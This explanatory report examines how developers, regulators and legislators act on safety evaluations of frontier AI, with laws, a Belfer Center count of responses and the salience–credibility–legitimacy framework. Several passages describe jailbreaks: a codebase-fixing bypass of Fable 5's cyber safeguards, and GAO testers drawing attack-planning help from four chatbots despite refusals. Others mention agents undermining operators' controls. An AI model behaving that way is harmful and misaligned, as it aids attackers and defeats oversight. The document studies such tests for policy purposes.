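# When Decision-Makers Act on Safety Evaluations of Frontier AI Systems

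## Evaluation reports and the people who can act on them

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, together with the software through which people use it. A single model may write code, answer virology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, so outsiders can learn very little about its dangers from its intended purpose. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers therefore test these models for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. An evaluation report describes the tests and their findings.

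A report has no effect until someone with power over the model or its use reads it and makes a decision based on it. That person may run the company that built the model, or be a minister, regulator, legislator or head of a hospital that wants to buy it. Researchers who study science and policy have found that such readers respond to how relevant, believable and fairly produced an assessment seems to them (its salience, credibility and legitimacy).

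Which models count as frontier models is partly a matter of convention. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looks for systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It has used training computation as a rough guide to find them. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, acknowledges that this approach could miss other systems that pose risks.

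### From a question to a judgement about risk

CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides evaluation design into deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. A full report therefore contains a question, a test, a result and a judgement about risk.

Nobody can directly test whether a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, so evaluators have to measure something related. One option is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with set marking criteria, which can test whether the model gives technically sound answers about dangerous agents. Another is an uplift study, which tests whether the model makes people better at planning an attack. Some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the evaluator compares how quickly and how well each group did. CSET calls the benchmark a model safety evaluation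 because it measures only the model's outputs, and the uplift study a contextual safety evaluation because it measures the model's effect on people. Red-teaming, in which testers try to break through a model's safeguards, is also contextual in this sense. Evaluators of hacking ability often give the model tools and have it search for a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system, a format that can be scored automatically.

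A raw score means little without a comparison. The AI Security Institute compares a model's scores with those of other leading models or of people, choosing experts or novices depending on whose misuse it is worried about. The score also depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out what the model can do by rewording prompts, adding tools, training the model further or getting around its refusals. A low score may reflect a weak model or weak elicitation, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which. The institute wrote that it was still a long way from being able to claim that its elicitation matched what a determined attacker might achieve. A score can also be too high if the evaluator refines its elicitation on the same tasks that it later uses for the test.

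Decision-makers most want the judgement, which is the part that measurement supports least. A model may know a great deal about pathogens that anyone could find with a web search. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND Corporation study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on the planning of biological attacks, which found that differences in participants' own expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. Results like this one go out of date quickly as models improve, but it remains difficult to separate the person's contribution from the model's.

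One way to constrain the judgement is to decide in advance which results should prompt action. A capability threshold is a testable ability that signals potentially severe risk and should trigger protective action once a model has it. AISI aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define which results would count as crossing it. It described this as a long-term ambition and thought the science too young for independent evaluators to certify any system as safe.

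### Who does the testing

In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model and usually reports the results in a system card, which it publishes with a new model and which often includes some outsiders' results. SB 53 roughly indicates the legal minimum. Before or at release, a large developer (one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year) must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, of the results, and of how far third-party evaluators took part. It may do so in a system card, and it may redact trade secrets or security details if it describes and justifies the redactions. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack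 or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI. A developer that signs its safety chapter must send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, before putting a model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's large-scale risks, the scoring and elicitation methods, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can form their own view. The developer must also justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced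 the decision.

In second-party evaluation, the developer hires an outside tester, such as a security firm that attacks the safeguards. The tester has its own reputation, but the developer is still its client.

In third-party evaluation, the tester is independent of the developer. Government institutes are the best-resourced example. By the time it wrote up its early lessons, AISI had published results on four large language models from major companies and had tested several models before release. It planned its work in tiers. Automated tests, with quality checks and reporting, take one to two weeks, and worrying results lead to another week or two of manual work. The most serious cases get a full round of expert red-teaming and possibly uplift studies, which can take several weeks. The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the US Commerce Department and has stopped publishing its evaluation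 reports, which Congress began asking about in August 2026, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Research organisations outside government also produce third-party reports, including the RAND study.

Even an independent evaluator needs the developer to provide access to the model. For models already on sale, signatories to the EU code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The American state laws are looser. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lists "third-party evaluator" among its definitions, so a developer could plausibly report a contractor and a wholly independent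 institute under the same heading.

### What each decision-maker can do

The developer's leadership has the widest choice, because it can act before anyone outside the company has used the model. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting who can buy it or how they may use it, or withdrawing or recalling a model already on sale. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. Milder options include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, or giving access to vetted users first and widening it later. Leadership also makes decisions about internal use, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company.

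The EU's AI Office can request documents from developers, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). New York's Attorney General will have a narrower power under the RAISE Act to sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations are failing to publish or file a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. A developer that accurately publishes an alarming assessment and follows its own framework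 does not violate the Act by releasing the model.

Ministers and government agencies can warn or advise a whole sector without acting against any particular model. In October 2026, CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls without being told to. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance draws on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models. Legislators can turn findings into legal duties, and they often rely on secondhand reports of those findings. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislature cited an expert report to the governor and testimony at hearings as evidence that AI models' abilities were advancing towards catastrophic risk.

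Organisations that deploy AI can refuse to buy a model, choose a competitor's, or keep a model away from sensitive work, but they depend on what the developer discloses. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to give certain documentation to the companies that build on them, and those companies now have a dedicated channel for reporting infringements to the AI Office, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

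### Laws and commitments in December 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way of showing compliance with the binding AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some of them about independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

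California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Besides publishing a report when they release a model, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The default schedule is every three months. The public cannot obtain those summaries through the state's public records law.

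Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication duties closely follow California's, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Act requires this statement to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not test results.

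An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day and adds independent audits of safety compliance. Congress has not overridden the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would limit developers' duties on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors proposed in November that more protective state laws should remain in force (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

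A developer's safety framework is its published plan for finding dangerous abilities and responding to them. It sets out the company's thresholds, the safeguards that follow, and who decides. Companies began writing these plans voluntarily, but *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from the frontier-model evaluator METR, now draws on both the EU code and SB 53. California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and New York will, which makes the commitments enforceable. The company still picks the thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

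An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a 30-day window in which companies can let the government examine powerful models before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by early August, and its tests cover hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House had not released the framework's text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

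In the autumn the heads of leading AI companies also signed a 308-word safety pact at the White House, under which they are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. KSL's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself* quotes David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading post on OpenAI's safety team, as saying the pact was "no substitute for hard law".

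## What counts as acting on a report, and how often it happens

Legislators have given officials new powers over frontier models, and companies have promised to follow their own safety frameworks. Neither establishes how often anyone acts on an evaluation report. Measuring that requires a definition of acting, because a report can influence a decision without anyone changing a model or writing a rule.

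### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The usual definitions come from research on how governments use social science. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss described seven meanings of research use, which later researchers usually condense into three. In instrumental use, a decision-maker acts directly on a finding to solve a problem. In conceptual use, the finding changes how the decision-maker understands a problem, and any effect on decisions comes later and less directly. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position one already holds, or pointing to research still under way as a reason not to act yet.

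The clearest AI example of instrumental use is an order from the US Commerce Department in June 2026. Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking abilities, and on 9 June it launched a public version, Fable 5, with cybersecurity safeguards. Officials came to believe that users could bypass those safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and Fable for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and relied on a power over emerging technologies that one expert said the department had never used before. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The administration lifted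 the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, as Cody writes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

Even in this case, officials may have used the jailbreak symbolically, to justify an order they wanted anyway because of an earlier quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what officials would have done without the finding, which outsiders seldom know.

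Conceptual use leaves fewer traces than instrumental use. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of results to promote a shared understanding among governments, industry and the public. A minister who was convinced by it that AI-assisted hacking was a present problem would have used it conceptually, even if no later decision mentioned it. In a 1977 article, Weiss observed that officials turn to research mainly to understand a problem and less often to find a solution. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career linking research to policy, thinks that conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. If the same holds for AI, a count of product changes and legal orders will miss much of the influence of evaluation reports.

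Critics often suspect symbolic use, but it is hard to prove. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its internal models and the effectiveness of its safety features. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's assessors can speak to, and can withhold information on grounds that include intellectual property. Transluce will see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it describes come largely from the announcements.

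Critics worry that the company will be able to advertise an outside assessment while controlling much of what the assessors can find. Developers openly want reassurance from such work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, lists building confidence in safety claims among the purposes of third-party assessment. But a company that commissions an assessment for reassurance may still fix a fault it turns up, so the motive alone does not show whether the company will act on the results. OpenAI's response to unwelcome results will be better evidence, and Apollo alone plans to spend four months inside the company.

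Different readers can also use the same report in different ways. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released the results of covert tests on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators tested two platforms with a mass-casualty scenario involving an explosive device and the other two with an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms at times refused requests or suspended accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to draw up plans that GAO judged largely viable.

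Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, responded by calling for legislation and announcing an early hearing. Other senators might learn from the tests that the threat is more serious than they had thought, which would be conceptual use. Hassan seems to have been concerned already, so her use may be closer to symbolic. That is not improper, since legislators need evidence to win votes for measures they favour.

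This overlap makes use hard to count. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry et al. repeat a warning that conceptual and symbolic use can become catch-all categories, which makes them weak measures. Almost any contact between an official and a report could count as one or the other. Some researchers therefore treat use as a scale that runs from receiving a report, to reading and understanding it, to changing one's thinking, to trying to get the results adopted. A scale records how far along this sequence each report got, but placing a case on it still depends on officials' memories or on documents.

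### Why attention and good judgement are different things from uptake

On such a scale, receiving a report already counts for something, but uptake starts higher, when someone considers the report in making a decision. An official who reads a system card and files it away, with no choice to make about the model, has not taken it up, while one who weighs the same results and decides to leave the model on the market has. Outside observers can't tell the two cases apart, because nothing happens to the model in either.

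Citations are easier to observe, but they mislead in a different way. California's legislature cited an expert report in the preamble to SB 53. That citation is evidence of conceptual or symbolic use because it is part of a decision, unlike a citation in another research paper. Citation counts will tend to capture symbolic use best, since people who want a report to justify a choice have good reason to name it. They will miss much instrumental use, because an engineer who repairs a safeguard after reading an evaluator's email doesn't need to cite it.

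People can agree that officials acted on a finding and still disagree about whether they should have, as they could over the June order. Anthropic complied but said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would in effect stop all new releases by frontier developers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. It also said the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Supporters of the order could reply that a government with reason to fear foreign military use should not wait for a complete technical case.

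Inaction can also be the right response to a report. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model. If a finding does not carry over to real use, a company that withdraws a product because of it makes a mistake. A higher rate of uptake is therefore desirable only to the extent that the findings warrant action.

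### The Belfer Center's count of company and government responses

The most direct evidence on how often companies and governments respond comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. The paper covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identifies 1,120 distinct findings in them, about two and a half per report.

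They then narrowed the list to adverse findings, which someone could reasonably expect a company or government to address. A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, 19% of the total. The standard was sensible because a company can hardly claim that a danger was invented if the industry's own plans describe it. However, it excludes any hazard that no framework mentions, however serious.

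The Belfer Center team's main result covers the 179 findings that met its preset criteria for significant risk. For each finding, the team searched the public record for a specific and proportionate company response. A response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 findings (86.0%) and found one for the other 25 (14.0%).

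In 2024, the British and American government institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and found that jailbreaks could draw out "answers that should have been prevented". In FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, a company spokesperson said that Anthropic was pleased to have worked with the institutes and called independent testing critical. That statement alone would not qualify under a rule like this, because it mentions no mitigation. Nor would a general description of a company's work to strengthen its safeguards, which is roughly what Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI sent to GAO after its covert tests. The GAO report appeared too late for the count. Its detailed findings do not name individual platforms, so outsiders cannot match a particular weakness to a particular repair.

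Government responses were also sparse. There was documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. The figure for companies has a different base, so the two can't be meaningfully subtracted. Binding action must have been rare partly because governments lacked the authority to take it. SB 53 and the AI Office's enforcement powers both arrived in the last eight months the study covers. For most of the period, officials who took a finding seriously could offer guidance or raise it with the company, but few could order a frontier developer to do anything.

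The June 2026 order against Anthropic is an obvious candidate for the single binding case because it had legal force, fell within the study's dates, and followed a finding about safeguards. But the study drew its findings from published evaluation reports, whereas Anthropic said the government had shared only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Unless somebody also published the finding, the count may omit the most forceful government response to a safeguard failure in this period.

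A Belfer Center paper emphasises the role of institutions. It compares evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly argues that no wider system of accountability exists to turn assessment findings into changes in how companies deploy models. On this account, one would expect a low response rate even from well-meaning companies, because an evaluator who publishes a finding cannot require an answer.

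### How far silent fixes could change the result

An obvious objection to the 86% figure is that companies may repair faults without saying who found them, and there are good reasons to think they do. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding whether to release a model. A developer in that cycle may see a repair as routine engineering and have no interest in publicising the weakness. Credit for the finding also depends on how the company writes up its tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a review of outside assessment, system cards vary substantially in how they describe third-party involvement and often omit details of the methods.

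Confidentiality can also hide companies' responses. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, while the company wrote its own summary of their main findings. An evaluator under such terms may know that the company fixed a fault but be unable to say so. Some findings will never become public, so they cannot appear among the 1,120. The true response rate could therefore be higher or lower, since companies might have fixed those faults promptly or buried the findings.

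The headline figure depends on the requirement for attribution, which excludes silent repairs. Companies visibly answered 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, so the true response rate is 25 plus the number of silent repairs, divided by 179.

| Unanswered findings that companies silently fixed | Findings with a response, out of 179 | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 14% |
| 15 (a tenth of the 154) | 40 | 22% |
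| 65 (about two-fifths) | 90 | 50% |
| 77 (half) | 102 | 57% |
| 116 (three-quarters) | 141 | 79% |

If companies silently fixed half of the unanswered findings, the response rate would be about 57%, four times the visible rate. For companies to have responded to more than half of all findings, they must have quietly dealt with at least 65 that they never publicly connected to a repair. Nobody outside the companies can rule that out. A modest amount of silent fixing would change the result little, since even 15 silent repairs would bring the rate only to 22%.

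The count can also overstate how often reports lead to effective responses. A company that announces a new safeguard and credits the evaluator has met the standard for a response, even if the safeguard doesn't work. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess the risks, so the people best placed to check a repair often cannot. If a fifth of the 25 visible repairs failed, the visible rate of effective responses would be 20 in 179, or 11%.

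The count can also miss reasoned disagreement. Suppose a company studies a finding, concludes that other public models already offer an attacker the same help, and leaves its model alone. Anthropic's argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak was close to this. The company has used the finding in a decision, so this is uptake, but there is no change to document. Unless the coders judged that doing nothing was proportionate, they would group the finding with those that nobody at the company had opened. The count measures repairs that a company has publicly credited, which is narrower than uptake.

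Pooling the findings also hides some variation. The single percentage combines academic papers with government tests and covers a period in which models and companies' practices changed a great deal. By the time the study appeared, companies had had more than three years to respond to a finding from the spring of 2023 but less than three months to respond to one from August 2026. Findings from the same report are probably not independent, since one decision by a developer could address several of them or leave them all unaddressed. The study also had no comparison group, like those in field experiments on officials' use of evidence, so it is unclear how many of the 25 changes companies would have made anyway.

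Because of these limits, the study is weak evidence of how companies behave in private but fairly strong evidence of what outsiders can confirm. A hospital choosing a model, or a regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry, cannot rely on repairs it cannot see. Prolonged silence may also do harm if it leads people to ignore the next report.

The Model Reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office could supply some of the missing information, since they must cover the influence of outside evaluators. That should help officials see which findings mattered, although developers will still be describing their own reasons. A summary that satisfies SB 53 could leave out everything the company changed because of outside testing.

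### When auditors tested the same products again

An outsider can detect a silent repair without the company's help by repeating the test. *Gender Shades* audited commercial face analysis software, which estimates attributes such as gender from a photograph. It tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in 2017, measured how their accuracy differed by gender and skin type, and publicly named the companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies' products again in August 2018 with the same set of images, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

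Within seven months of the first audit, all three original targets had released new versions that narrowed the gaps in accuracy between men and women and between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while overall error fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The companies that the first audit had left out performed much worse in 2018. Amazon's product made errors on 31.37% of darker-skinned women and 8.66% of all faces, and Kairos's on 22.50% and 6.60%.

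All three companies responded, compared with the Belfer Center figure of 14%, but the two studies measured different things. Raji and Buolamwini did not need a company to credit them, because they could detect an unannounced repair from a better score on the second test. However, their method also counts improvements that a company would have made without the audit. Amazon and Kairos provide a useful comparison, but the first audit did not test them, so we don't know whether they were also improving from a worse starting point. Some of the gain might also reflect companies preparing for a benchmark they now knew about. Still, all three companies improved most on the group the first audit had singled out, which is hard to explain as coincidence, and publicity probably caused a good part of the change.

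Frontier developers might respond less readily for several reasons. Raji and Buolamwini could test products already on sale and retest them months later without special access. Frontier evaluators often depend on the developer for access, so a company can prevent them from checking its repairs by declining a second round of testing. The face-analysis results were also easy to act on, because an error rate for each group of people showed where a product was failing and customers could compare it with a competitor's. A finding that a model might help someone plan an attack involves a longer argument, and evaluators often have to withhold the prompts that would let others reproduce it.

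Commercial incentives also differ. A company that reduces errors on darker-skinned women's faces has a more accurate product to sell, so the fix the auditors wanted was also good business. Fixing a dangerous ability in a frontier model may take something away from customers. The Fable 5 jailbreak, as Anthropic described it, consisted of having the model find and fix flaws in a codebase, which many paying users want done. A developer that blocks such requests reduces both the model's value and its risk, and it will want much stronger evidence before doing so than IBM or Microsoft needed to improve a classifier.

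## Three properties that make information usable: salience, credibility and legitimacy

A developer that demands stronger evidence before it blocks a popular use of its model is questioning a report's credibility. Other readers may accept the evidence and still do nothing, because the report isn't relevant to any choice they face (salience) or because they think the process behind it was unfair (legitimacy). Research on environmental policy distinguishes these three properties. Cash, Clark and colleagues set them out in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, and followed it with *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), an article in PNAS.

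Cash and colleagues started from a familiar problem in which decision-makers lack the information they need while scientists produce information that nobody uses. The usual remedy was to protect credibility by having scientists work at a distance from politics, peer-review one another's results, and then hand over a report. Cash and colleagues agreed that credibility mattered but thought this remedy neglected salience and legitimacy.

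Two international assessments illustrate the neglect. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had an obvious audience in the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those governments had little interest in the questions the assessors chose, and they largely ignored the result. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, prioritized credibility by using peer review and vetting participants carefully. In the panel's early years, participants from developing countries began to object that it lacked their scientists and perspectives.

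The biodiversity case is the stronger evidence because the intended readers ignored the assessment. The climate panel survived the complaint, so its early history shows that people can object to a technically careful process as unfair, but not that such an objection will end it.

### How the authors built the framework

Cash and colleagues reviewed earlier research on science and decision-making, and compared their emerging ideas with the experience of scientists, managers and officials at workshops in 2001 and 2002, held in cities including Rio de Janeiro, Trieste, Abuja and Chiang Mai. They also compared cases in four fields: groundwater on the US Great Plains, forecasts of El Niño (a recurring climate pattern that shifts rainfall), crop breeding at an international maize and wheat centre, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. The clearest successes were an aquifer model in Nebraska and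 climate forecasts for Pacific islands, both of which users had helped to shape.

This method is good for developing a theory but weak for testing one, because in most of the cases the researchers would have known the outcome when they judged how salient, credible and legitimate the information had been. The crop-breeding reforms were an exception, as they were too new to have a known outcome. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on communicating volcanic crises, the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. More cases make coincidence less likely but do not remove the problem of hindsight.

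### What the three words mean

Salience is the relevance of information to the choices an actor faces, or to choices that affect that actor. It depends on timing and scale as well as topic. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall, and even accurate information has no salience if it arrives after the decision.

Information is credible to an actor who thinks it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Actors judge the source as well as the facts and causal explanations. Most readers cannot check the facts and explanations themselves, so they rely on signs such as which people and organisations were involved.

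Legitimacy is whether an actor sees the process behind the information as unbiased and fair, with proper regard for different people's values, concerns and circumstances. To judge this, actors look at who took part and who did not, and at how the organisers chose participants and produced, vetted and released the information.

Cash and colleagues call all three "attributions", meaning that people ascribe them to information by their own standards. Their example is a state's plan for an underground water supply. State officials may think it salient because it allocates water across the whole state, credible because the state's best geologists did the work and other experts reviewed it, and legitimate because the state owns the water. Local landowners may object that the same plan ignores their concerns, that the geologists don't understand local conditions, and that nobody consulted them about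 rules affecting their livelihoods.

Evaluation reports can divide readers in the same way. A test of how well a model finds software flaws may matter a lot to a minister responsible for cybersecurity but very little to a hospital that wants help writing letters, so any claim that a report is salient or legitimate has to specify for whom.

People are more inclined to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. If a respected regulator takes an evaluation report seriously, other officials may do so too, without learning anything new about the tests.

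### One expert, two experts, two decision-makers

Cash and colleagues introduce the properties one at a time through a thought experiment, which they call a set of caricatures. It begins with one scientist and one decision-maker who work in separate institutions. Because there is no rival expert and nobody else has a stake in the decision, the scientist's work only has to be relevant to it. But the two may have different ideas of what is relevant. *Bridging the Science–Policy Divide* (Reid 2004) describes a common mismatch in which policy-makers want applied findings and best judgement while scientists pursue basic research and statistical significance. Unless the scientist and the decision-maker talk, the scientist will probably answer the wrong question.

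If another scientist, from a different discipline or part of the world, gives conflicting advice that addresses the decision equally well, the decision-maker will probably listen to whoever seems more credible, meaning more plausible or accurate. Relevance cannot replace credibility, because a decision-maker is likely to ignore advice that seems unsound even if it answers the right question.

Suppose one scientist advises two decision-makers with different interests. The way the scientist frames the problem, the concerns the work addresses and the options it considers may all favour one of them. The decision-maker who feels shut out may reject relevant and technically sound information because the process seems unfair.

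The thought experiment separates the properties neatly, but credibility matters even when experts don't disagree, and legitimacy matters even when there is only one decision-maker. When a developer sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, there may be no rival expert, yet officials still have to decide whether to believe the developer's account of its own tests. A single official may also think a report illegitimate because it left out the people the official represents.

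### Thresholds and balance

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A decision-maker uses information only if its salience, credibility and legitimacy each reach a minimum level, or threshold.
2. A surplus of one property does not make up for a shortage of another.
3. Efforts to raise one property can lower another.
4. Producers of information therefore succeed by keeping all three properties above their thresholds, even if that means accepting less of one than they could have had.

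Much of the argument depends on step 2. Cash and colleagues hold that excellent methods cannot make up for an irrelevant question, so they think it dangerous to concentrate on credibility alone. The requirement also becomes harder to meet as the number of audiences grows. A report for a developer, a regulator and a legislature must pass nine judgements, three for each reader, and a change that reassures one reader may put off another.

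Thresholds differ between issues and can shift as an issue develops. The US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups of stakeholders, who helped set its agenda and so made it more salient and legitimate. More selective expert analysis followed, to build credibility. Cash and colleagues claim that thresholds exist but do not try to say where they lie, and they admit they found no formula for balancing the three properties.

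The working paper and the 2003 article also state the claim with different degrees of confidence. One passage of the working paper says that efforts to link knowledge to action are effective "only if" they are sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate with several audiences at once. Another says that falling below a threshold makes failure likely, and the 2003 article says only that such efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they enhance all three. One influential report that its readers thought unfair would refute the strict version. It would not refute the weaker version, which is about how often reports succeed and is much easier to believe.

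### When the properties conflict and when they support each other

The same step can help or hurt, depending on how people carry it out and who is watching. The working paper describes both effects.

| Aim | How the effort can backfire | How it can help with the other properties |
|---|---|---|
| More salience, by involving decision-makers | The science looks politically biased, which lowers credibility | Participants contribute local knowledge and come to see the process as partly their own |
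| More credibility, by relying on experts | Isolated experts ask less useful questions, and people outside feel excluded | A wider range of experts asks new questions and admits groups that had no voice |
| More legitimacy, by including more groups | The focus moves away from what a particular reader needs, or the science looks politically biased | Different kinds of knowledge make the result more complete, and decision-makers get closer to the choice of questions |

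Crop breeding clearly shows how the three properties can conflict. Scientists in conventional breeding programmes kept control of the research because they worried that they could not standardise their field trials if farmers took part. The work remained credible to other scientists, but the crops did not suit local conditions or the way farmers managed their land, and they lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as taste and ease of storage. Farmers had no part in the process and did not regard it as legitimate.

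Jebeile (2024) argues in *From regional climate models to usable information* that a conflict between salience and credibility is sometimes unavoidable. The Swiss climate scenarios of 2018 began with European simulations that divided the map into squares 12 kilometres across, too coarse for a mountainous country. Scientists refined the results to squares 2 kilometres across and converted them into measures that users wanted, such as indices of drought and heat stress. Each step made the results more useful but also more uncertain. Jebeile thinks that modellers can increase legitimacy without reducing credibility, but that fully meeting users' needs requires giving up some credibility.

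AI evaluators face the same trade-off when they judge risk from a benchmark score. They must make assumptions about who would attack, what else the attackers know and which safeguards would stop them, and a sceptical developer can dispute each one.

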